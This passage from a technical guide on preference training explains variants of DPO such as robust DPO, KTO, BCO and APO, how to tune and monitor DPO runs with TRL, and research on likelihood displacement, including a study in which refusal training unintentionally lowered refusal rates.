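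Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews with GPT-2-large, swapping 40 per cent of the labels in 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The low scores for conservative DPO and IPO make sense because both have small targets when labels conflict this often, with IPO's average target shrinking to a fifth of its normal size.

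The true error rate of real data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51 per cent, ordinary DPO by 46 and conservative DPO by 39. Conservative DPO used the rate that worked best for robust DPO, so tuning its rate separately might have narrowed the gap.

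All of this assumes that errors are random. A judge that prefers long answers makes systematic errors, which neither loss can correct.

### Ties

Developers often discard pairs in which the two responses are about equally good, as the developers of Llama 3 did (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). Keeping such a pair and labelling one response as preferred trains the policy on a nearly random label.

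Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with one of two older extensions that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper version, judges declare a tie when they cannot perceive a difference:

P(chosen wins) = σ(u − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(u − α) · σ(−u − α)

The constant α sets how often judges declare ties. Chen and colleagues use α = ln 3, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2, the chosen response wins with probability 0.71, loses with probability 0.04 and ties with probability 0.25. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. For a pair with a winner, this is the offset loss of Amini and colleagues with a fixed offset of 1.1. For a tie, the loss pushes the margin towards zero. The second version, by Davidson, behaves similarly but pushes less strongly.

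The translation test used 32 translations of each sentence, sampled from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. A second test covered summarisation with Pythia 2.8B. Adding ties to ordinary DPO as if one response had won lowered performance at nearly every level of KL divergence. The two new losses avoided that drop and kept the policy closer to the reference. Keeping ties therefore mainly reduces drift, and a developer who cares only about benchmark scores can still discard them.

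### Single responses marked good or bad

DPO needs a pair of responses to compare, so it can't use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a loss for such data. They based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from it, and feel losses more than gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

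KTO gives each response a value. With r for the response's log-ratio and z₀ for the baseline, the value is

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad response

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. The logistic function replaces prospect theory's power function, which was numerically unstable in training.

The baseline z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and the baseline is 3. A good response with a log-ratio of 8 has a value of σ(0.5), or 0.62. If training raises the log-ratio to 13 and the baseline to 8, the value is still 0.62. The value rises only if the good response's log-ratio increases relative to the average for the policy's own responses.

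KTO estimates the baseline without sampling from the policy, which would be slow. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute, and no gradient passes through it. If the model has already gone through SFT on the same good responses, the developer can set the baseline to zero.

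The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad responses. If there is one good response for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

This recommendation fits poorly with the motivation from prospect theory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents KTO as a method in which a thumbs-down should have more effect than a thumbs-up, yet the default weights are equal and the recommended range favours good responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad responses more weight only for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more. They also accept that people almost certainly do not value text the way they value money. Prospect theory is best seen as the source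 of the loss's shape, and the reason to use that shape is its experimental results.

The shape matters because the gradient is strongest for responses near the baseline and close to zero for those far above or below it. In DPO, by contrast, a badly misranked pair keeps its full weight. KTO therefore learns little from a response labelled good that the policy has made very unlikely, which helps if the label is wrong but can cause underfitting if the example is hard. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the value with its logarithm, so that hard examples kept their weight, the score on GSM8K fell by 11 points. Removing the baseline lowered it by 4 points.

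The main comparison in the KTO paper splits each preference pair into one good and one bad response for KTO. KTO and DPO both started from Zephyr's SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback. KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K and DPO scored 40.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6 and DPO 44.1, while their general knowledge and programming scores were within a point of each other. KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K when trained on only one response per prompt, which halves the data.

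One test of KTO on unbalanced data discarded up to 90 per cent of the good responses before training Llama 7B, with λ_D raised to 13.3. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full dataset. But DPO was a weak baseline, because preference training of any kind gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over SFT in these experiments. A second test used Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, with one response per prompt and 72 per cent less data. KTO's win rate was 63.1 per cent and DPO's was 60.0, but the margins of error were nearly 4 points each. These results show that KTO can work without paired responses, but they are weaker evidence that it beats DPO.

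Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for feedback that is already binary, and for pairs with many errors or contradictions. They expect DPO to do better when the pairs are clean and consistent. They also found that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's.

### A classifier for good and bad responses

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a simpler idea. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) trains the policy so that its implicit reward r̂ separates good responses from bad ones:

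L = −log σ(r̂ − δ) for a good response

L = −log σ(δ − r̂) for a bad response

They prove that, for a pair, the sum of these two losses is always greater than the DPO loss, so minimising the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The shift δ tightens this bound. For example, if the implicit reward is −2 for the good response and −3 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.31 and the two classifier losses sum to 2.18 without a shift. With δ at the midpoint, −2.5, they sum to 0.95. In training, δ is a moving average of the midpoint between the mean rewards of good and bad responses.

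The shift also has a drawback. Without it, the loss pushes a good response's probability back up whenever it falls below its probability under the reference model. A shift that decreases along with the rewards removes most of this upward push.

BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts that lead to thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. If a model writes well but programs badly, most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from programming prompts. The policy could then learn to recognise a prompt's subject instead of what makes a response good. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt comes from the thumbs-up data, and multiply the loss on each thumbs-down response by those odds. The weight is 4 if the probability is 0.8, and 0.25 if it is 0.2.

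On HH-RLHF, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. The classifier loss with the shift beat DPO in two of four model-dataset combinations. Jung and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, which may have disadvantaged KTO if it needs a higher learning rate. They also report that the full method beat the alternatives on three datasets of simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Unlike KTO, BCO gives full weight to a badly misclassified response, so it is probably more sensitive to wrong labels.

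### Chosen responses that are worse than the model's own

DPO's loss does not determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. That matters when the chosen response is much better or worse than what the model would write itself. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) proposes a family of losses, anchored preference optimisation (APO), that controls the direction. According to Hugging Face, the two forms work as follows:

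- APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own.
- APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected one more strongly. It suits a model that already writes better responses than the chosen ones.

The worked pair from the derivation started at log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one. APO-zero favours moving them to −39 and −42, while APO-down favours moving them to −45 and −48.

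The paper tested these losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where they consistently outperformed conventional ones. In the best of its four datasets, each chosen response was an AI model's revision of the rejected one. Weak chosen responses do not always require APO-down, since plain DPO also improved the students trained on them in Geng and colleagues' experiments. APO-zero may be more useful for their two failed datasets, in which very good responses became less likely. A developer can decide between the two forms by having a judge compare the chosen responses with the model's own answers to a few hundred of the prompts.

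### Matching the loss to the labels

| Labels | Loss | What to set | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs, short run | DPO | β | Margins keep growing in longer runs |
| Clean pairs, many passes | IPO | β, tuned separately from DPO's | Same target for close and clear wins |
| Random errors, rate unknown | Conservative DPO | ε | Preferences weaker than the true ones |
| Random errors, rate roughly known | Robust DPO | ε, rather too low than too high | No lower limit on a memorised pair |
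| Many ties | Rao-Kupper or Davidson version of DPO | How often equal responses tie | Less drift, but little gain in quality |
| Single responses, good or bad | KTO | λ_D and λ_U, from the counts | Hard examples have little effect |
| Single responses, with good and bad ones from different kinds of prompt | BCO | Prompt classifier | Wrong labels keep their full weight |
| Chosen responses better than the model's own | APO-zero | β | Imitation of flaws in the chosen responses |
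| Chosen responses worse than the model's own | APO-down | β | Loss of good behaviour if the judgement is wrong |

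## Running the training and choosing a checkpoint

A DPO run repeats the same few operations on each batch of pairs, and a library such as TRL handles most of them. The developer's main job is to choose the settings and which saved version of the model to keep. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that a poor combination of learning rate and β can leave a model worse than it was before DPO.

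### One run in order

The first step is to format each example for TRL as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. TRL can also extract the prompt from two full conversations that begin the same way, but Hugging Face recommends giving it explicitly. For chat data, TRL applies the model's chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking. This should be the template used in SFT, so that the policy continues training on the same format.

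Formatting errors are easy to miss. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's account of training a small open model, describes a bug that removed custom system prompts from the training samples. The standard metrics did not reveal it, and the developers found it only through informal testing. Reading a few formatted examples before training takes little time and can catch such errors.

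The trainer then runs the policy and the reference model over both responses in each pair. It ignores the prompt and padding tokens and adds up the log-probabilities of the rest, which gives four numbers per pair. If the developer has stored the reference values, only the policy has to run. The loss takes four lines of code:

```
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
reference_gap = reference_chosen - reference_rejected
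margin = beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)
loss = -logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

For the example pair from the derivation, the policy's gap is −39 + 42 = 3 and the reference's is −40 + 38 = −2. The difference is 5, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

Finally, the trainer computes the gradient, updates the policy and moves on to the next batch. TRL logs its metrics every 10 steps and every 500 steps saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that point.

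### The main settings

The table compares TRL's defaults, as documented when version 1.10 was the latest stable release, with the settings that Mahadik and colleagues used.

| Setting | TRL default | Mahadik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Pairs per update | 8 per processor | 128 in total |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
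| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 4,096, or 2,048 for UltraFeedback |
| Warm-up | None | First 10% of steps |
| Evaluation during training | Off | On saved checkpoints, as separate jobs |

The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, is usually much lower for DPO than for SFT. According to the reading note on Hugging Face's work, the best rate is about a tenth of the SFT rate. Mahadik and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and got their best overall DPO results at rates 4 to 75 times lower. SFT trains the model to produce particular text and has little left to change once that text is probable. The DPO loss has no such end point, so large steps can quickly damage a model that already works. A high learning rate did this to Llama 3 8B in Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs.

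Adapters need a higher rate, about 10⁻⁵ according to Hugging Face, because only the new parameters are learning.

Such small steps also require precise arithmetic. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a parameter with a value of 0.02 changes by roughly 0.000001 per step. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding would erase the change. When TRL loads a model by name, it keeps the weights in 32-bit precision by default, which avoids this problem.

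β interacts with the learning rate. AdamW, the default optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying every gradient by a constant makes little difference. At the start of training β is just such a constant, because every pair has the same weight. Its effect comes later. Once the log-ratios of the two responses are 20 apart, the pair's weight is 0.12 at β = 0.1 but 0.45 at β = 0.01. With a low β, pairs that the policy already separates well keep pushing it further, and the learning rate determines how fast. The two therefore have to be tuned together.

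Advice on β has changed. An older version of Hugging Face's guide suggested values from 0.1 to 0.5, and the *DPO guide* for users of Thinking Machines' training tools recommends starting at 0.1. Liu and colleagues got their best results at 0.01 and 0.02, and Mahadik and colleagues often got theirs at 0.01.

The batch size and the number of passes determine how many updates the policy gets. With 60,000 pairs and one processor, TRL's defaults of three passes in batches of eight give 22,500 updates, while one pass in batches of 128 gives 469. A developer who copied the learning rate from the 128-pair set-up into TRL's default one would apply it to 48 times as many updates. Developers who lack the memory for large batches can add up the gradients from several small ones before each update. Mahadik and colleagues reached a batch size of 128 by putting one pair on each of eight processors and accumulating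 gradients over 16 rounds.

The maximum length covers the prompt and response together, and TRL cuts any excess from the end. A long response therefore loses its conclusion and the token that marks its end. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, no response tokens are left to compare. The default of 1,024 tokens is too short for many current datasets. For example, responses in Geng and colleagues' best small-model data averaged over 700 tokens, excluding the prompt. Measuring the lengths before training helps in choosing a limit that truncates few pairs.

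### Reading the log

TRL logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, that of the rejected responses, and the average margin between the two. It also logs the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, and the policy's log-probabilities for both responses, without subtracting the reference model's.

A negative reward means only that the policy gives the response a lower probability than the reference model does, as a post in the Hugging Face forum thread *DPOConfig* explains. It does not mean that training has failed. In a sample log from the teaching text *2.2 Training Metrics* by walkinglabs, the rewards at step 5 are −0.016 for chosen responses and −0.047 for rejected ones, so the margin is positive although both rewards are negative. By step 15 the chosen reward has risen to 0.231 and the margin to 0.342.

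Rewards from runs with different values of β are not comparable. A chosen reward of −0.5 means the log-probability has fallen by 5 at β = 0.1, but by 50 at β = 0.01. The raw log-probabilities show the size of the fall directly.

Libraries can also scale their metrics differently. At step 50 of the sample log in Thinking Machines' guide, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215. The logged margin is 0.00215, exactly a tenth of that, which suggests that the code multiplied by β a second time. The logged loss of 0.684 fits the larger figure, since an average margin of 0.00215 could not produce a loss below 0.692. The accuracy in the same log is 57 per cent of 255 pairs, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so a single batch is weak evidence of progress.

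| Quantity | Healthy pattern | Worrying pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Starts near 0.693 and falls gradually | Stays near 0.693 | Learning rate too low, or a formatting error |
| Accuracy | Rises gradually above 50% | Nears 100% very early | Style gives away the chosen response |
| Margin | Grows, then slows | Keeps growing while answers get worse | Over-optimisation |
| Chosen log-probability | Steady, or falls slightly | Falls almost as fast as the rejected one | Likelihood displacement |
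| Gradient norm | Varies within a stable range | Repeated spikes or invalid numbers | Learning rate too high, or faulty data |

These patterns are reasons to read some of the model's answers, but none of them is enough to tell whether the model has improved. The forum post mentions reports of margins improving while answers got worse, especially when the pairs were few or too similar. Lambert shows a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses gradually fell.

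### The 2026 hyperparameter study

Mahadik and colleagues tested DPO's learning rate and β over a dense grid of settings. They used five Qwen3 base models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on the Olmo 3 Instruct data, then ran DPO for one pass of about 2,000 steps over 258,622 pairs from the Olmo 3 Instruct preference dataset.

The researchers trained every model with the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also tried extra combinations, for a total of 10 to 18 per model. They repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback, and with three Llama models on the Olmo data. The DPO runs and their evaluations took 11,849 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

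The evaluation used eleven benchmarks. Seven had fixed answers or automatic checks, including GSM8K, IFEval and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The other four were chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating computed from comparisons with a pool of other models' answers. Two models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judged the chat answers separately. To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers expressed each score as a number of standard deviations from the average across settings, then took the mean.

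At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win roughly 84 per cent of comparisons with the worst. DPO scored 176 points higher than the SFT model, which corresponds to a win rate of 73 per cent. If both figures refer to the same best setting, the worst setting was about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it in two out of three comparisons.

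The best setting also depended on the benchmarks. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that model.

| Qwen3 model | Best on all eleven (learning rate, β) | Best on chat | Best on fixed-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷*, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
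| 8B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷*, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶*, 0.02 |

Larger models generally did better with lower learning rates, at least on chat. The better results with β = 0.01 are less informative, because 0.01 was the lowest value tested and the highest was 0.04 for every model except the 4B one. The study did not compare either value with TRL's default of 0.1.

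### Which measurements to trust

Validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training, was a poor way to choose settings. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice by its regret, from 0 for the best setting in the grid to 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat and 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests. For the 0.6B model, that setting was the worst in the grid for chat.

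Part of the problem is that the loss depends on β, but comparing learning rates at a fixed β did not solve it, as the rank correlation between loss and overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five models. Accuracy on the training pairs, which does not depend on β in this way, ranked the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models but poorly for the others.

In an earlier set of searches over a wider range of settings, selecting by validation loss worked better on the fixed-answer tests, with an average regret of 0.16, but the regret on chat was still 0.39. Those runs started from differently trained SFT models, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

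Rankings of the settings agreed much more across chat benchmarks than across fixed-answer ones. The average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for pairs of fixed-answer benchmarks. The researchers note that the low agreement is partly expected because the fixed-answer benchmarks test such different skills. The two judges' rankings were also similar for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.90 or higher, but differed for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the correlation was −0.27.

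Judges that agree may still share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. The results for Llama 3.1 8B may be a sign of this. The ranking of settings by length-controlled AlpacaEval score correlated negatively, at weak to moderate strength, with the rankings by Elo (−0.17), Arena-Hard (−0.28) and MT-Bench (−0.42), although those three agreed closely with one another. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that AlpacaEval's format, in which the judge answers with a single token, is the cause, but its correction for length could also explain the difference.

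### Settings from another model or dataset

Reusing settings from a smaller model was risky. On chat, the rankings of the nine shared settings agreed between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and among the three larger ones, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. The best setting for both small models, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01, had a regret of 0.997 on all benchmarks for the 4B model and 0.287 for the 8B model. The difference is hard to attribute to size alone, and some of it may be due to chance because each setting had only one training run.

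Changing the dataset had an even larger effect on the biggest models. The best of the nine settings for the Olmo data was the worst for UltraFeedback at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate worked best at every size, and the highest β worked best from 1.7 billion parameters up.

The length of the run may be part of the reason. One pass over UltraFeedback took 469 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the Olmo data, so the policy was updated fewer times. For the two largest models, the best learning rate was four times higher with UltraFeedback, which almost exactly makes up for the smaller number of steps. A developer who changes the size of the dataset should therefore expect to change the learning rate too, even if the kind of data stays the same.

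Partial runs of the target model were a better guide. After 600 steps, about 30 per cent of the run, the ranking on all benchmarks correlated with the final one at 0.76 to 0.90 for models up to 8B, and at 0.63 for the 14B model. For the 4B model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. But rankings could still fluctuate. With UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model's chat scores was 0.08 after 96 steps and 0.72 after 144.

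### Tuning on a limited budget

Mahadik and colleagues recommend a small search over learning rate and β for each new model and dataset, with several chat benchmarks to choose the setting and fixed-answer tests to check for losses. They advise using partial runs to narrow the field, and extending the range if the winner is at its edge. For a model of about 8 billion parameters and a few hundred thousand pairs, this could work as follows:

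1. Fix the other settings: one pass, 128 pairs per update, a 10 per cent warm-up and a maximum length that truncates few pairs.
2. Start six runs, combining learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01 and 0.05.
3. Stop each run at 30 per cent and compare the models with one another and with the SFT model, on at least two chat benchmarks and the fixed-answer tests that matter most for the product.
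4. Continue the best two to the end. If one of them is at the edge of the range, try a setting beyond it.

The six partial runs and two continuations take as much compute as 3.2 full runs. A full run of the 8B model in the study took about 105 H100 hours, so training for the search would take around 340 hours, compared with 630 for six full runs. These figures exclude evaluation, which made up 29 per cent of the study's total.

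The runs in step 2 should use the learning-rate schedule of a full run. The study measured checkpoints partway through full runs, when the learning rate was still high. In a run planned to last only 600 steps, the rate would fall to zero by the end, and the settings might rank differently.

Automated search methods are unlikely to help at this scale. In simulations based on the study's results, several beat random search when the time budget was eight times the duration of a full run and two runs could go at once. When the budget was the duration of one full run, none did detectably better, because time ran out before there were results to guide the search.

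The starting values in step 2 are based on one model family, two datasets and the standard DPO loss. The three Llama models did best overall at learning rates of 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶, and their rankings differed from those of similar-sized Qwen3 models in two of three comparisons. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the best learning rate may not keep falling as models grow to 70 billion. For another family, a much larger model or a loss such as SimPO, the procedure still makes sense but the range should be wider. With only a few thousand pairs, 30 per cent of a run is too few steps to rank the runs, so it is better to finish every one.

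### Choosing the checkpoint

The last checkpoint is not always the best. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch. Saving about ten checkpoints per run, as Mahadik and colleagues did, lets you return to an earlier one. With TRL's default interval of 500 steps, a 469-step run would save no checkpoints before the end.

Evaluating every checkpoint by hand is tedious. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how each saved checkpoint of SmolLM3 automatically started an evaluation job. The developers used this set-up for pretraining, but it also suits DPO. Each evaluation should measure the length of the answers and include a fixed set of prompts whose answers someone reads.

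The highest of many scores is also likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their AlpacaEval scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the figure Gorbatovski and colleagues report. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. The developer should therefore choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its performance on another, ideally with a different judge. If the two judges disagree about the winner, Mahadik and colleagues recommend adding human assessment before any important deployment decision. The final comparison should also include the SFT model, since keeping it is better than releasing a DPO model that does not beat it.

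## When the loss falls and the model gets worse

The earlier worked pair has reference log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one, with β = 0.1. If training brings the policy's log-probabilities to −45 and −60, the log-ratios are −5 and −22, so the margin is 1.7 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.168. The run looks successful, but the chosen response is now about 148 times less likely than before training.

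The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so other responses must have gained what these two lost. That amount is tiny, because a log-probability of −40 is about 4 chances in 10¹⁸. The change matters because it happens token by token, and many other responses share those tokens. If the chosen response has 50 tokens, their typical probability has fallen from 0.45 to 0.41, so at each step about 4 percentage points have moved to other tokens. The DPO loss does not determine which tokens gain, just as it did not determine the probability of response C in the three-response example.

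### When the fall is harmless

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. A model that becomes less likely to write "Ice floats because it is less dense" and more likely to write "Ice is less dense, so it floats" is no worse. They call the displacement catastrophic if much worse responses gain probability, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Because DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, they suggest that displacement is often benign in that kind of training.

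Some of the fall is a matter of arithmetic. For responses sampled from the reference model,

E[log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of such responses falls as soon as the policy differs from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument from this identity that DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely, but the argument goes too far because the average covers both chosen and rejected responses. When the policy in the sky example moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the average log-ratio under the reference was −0.51, but the log-probability of the Rayleigh answer rose by 0.59.

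The argument does hold if the chosen responses on their own look like samples from the reference. This can happen when the developer has already used them for SFT and the model has fitted them closely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) found that the fall was worse after longer SFT. A moderate fall after such training is not a concern if the model's sampled answers are still good. The training log can't show whether they are, because it records the probability of the chosen responses but not which responses became more likely instead.

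### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues showed catastrophic displacement by training models with DPO on a single prompt, which presented a statement and asked whether the model would say something like it. The preferred and rejected answers were one word each. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at one stage of training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely in some runs. Switching from DPO to IPO did not prevent the effect.

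The cause is how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has an output vector. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state. When the chosen and rejected responses are each a single token, the DPO gradient moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. If the two output vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction can point away from both.

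In the simplified example below, the first coordinate measures how strongly a word denies something. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1) − (2, 1) = (−1, 0), and training moves the hidden state two units in that direction.

| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (2, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
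| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But the model mostly answers "Yes", because "Yes" is even less of a denial than "No". Training also changes the output vectors, which this example leaves out.

In the real experiment, DPO moved probability to an answer with the opposite meaning, but more training moved it back. By step 5, "Yes" had gained 0.40 probability on average in the OLMo runs. By step 25, most of the probability was on lower-case "no" with a space before it, and at step 100 it was still on forms of "no".

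### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

If H_w = (3, 0), a rejected response with H_l = (4, 1) scores 12 − 9 = 3, while one with H_l = (0, 4) scores 0 − 9 = −9. The theory predicts that training on pairs with higher scores reduces the chosen response's probability more. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

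To test the prediction, the researchers took 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, formed five subsets of 512 with increasing scores, and ran DPO on each subset separately. For every model tested, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. Chosen responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs, and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

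The score partly measures response length. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected response raises the score. Razin and colleagues did not compare the score with length alone as a predictor, and length might have done fairly well. For filtering, they average the hidden states over tokens instead of summing them, which avoids favouring pairs with long chosen responses.

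### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from an attempt by Razin and colleagues to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If one answer refused and the other complied, the refusal became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

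Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70 per cent of pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The loss fell as intended, and none of the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety.

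The training took only 12 updates, on about 370 pairs in batches of 32, but the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ was five times TRL's default. Razin and colleagues had chosen the highest rate at which the loss still fell over one pass. A lower rate might have done less damage, although the problem of pairs with two similar refusals would have remained.

Filtering out the similar pairs worked best. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Training on less data cannot alone explain the rise, because it would at most have left the rate unchanged. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Such a severe filter suits a small dataset built for one behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether it helps with general instruction-following.

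The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. A developer who has refusal labels can therefore start by dropping both kinds and keeping pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. This doesn't require hidden states. A falling refusal rate on a fixed set of unsafe prompts is a sign of the problem.

### Adding an SFT term, or DPO-Positive

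Another remedy is to raise the chosen response's probability directly, by adding its SFT loss to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w | x)

DPO's upward push on the chosen log-probability is β times the pair's weight. For the worked pair, this is 0.05 at the start and 0.015 at a margin of 1.7. The added SFT term pushes with a constant strength of λ. At λ = 0.1, it is twice as strong as DPO's push at the start and more than six times as strong at a margin of 1.7, where DPO does little to keep the chosen log-probability from falling. If the SFT term is averaged over tokens instead of summed, λ has to be larger to have the same effect.

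In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Its best coefficient was λ = 0.1 for Llama and λ = 1 for Gemma, so λ needs tuning. The combined loss, like ORPO, is a poor choice when the chosen responses are weak. Adding the SFT term also lowered SimPO's win rate in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

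L_DPOP = −E[log σ(margin − βλ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_w | x)))]

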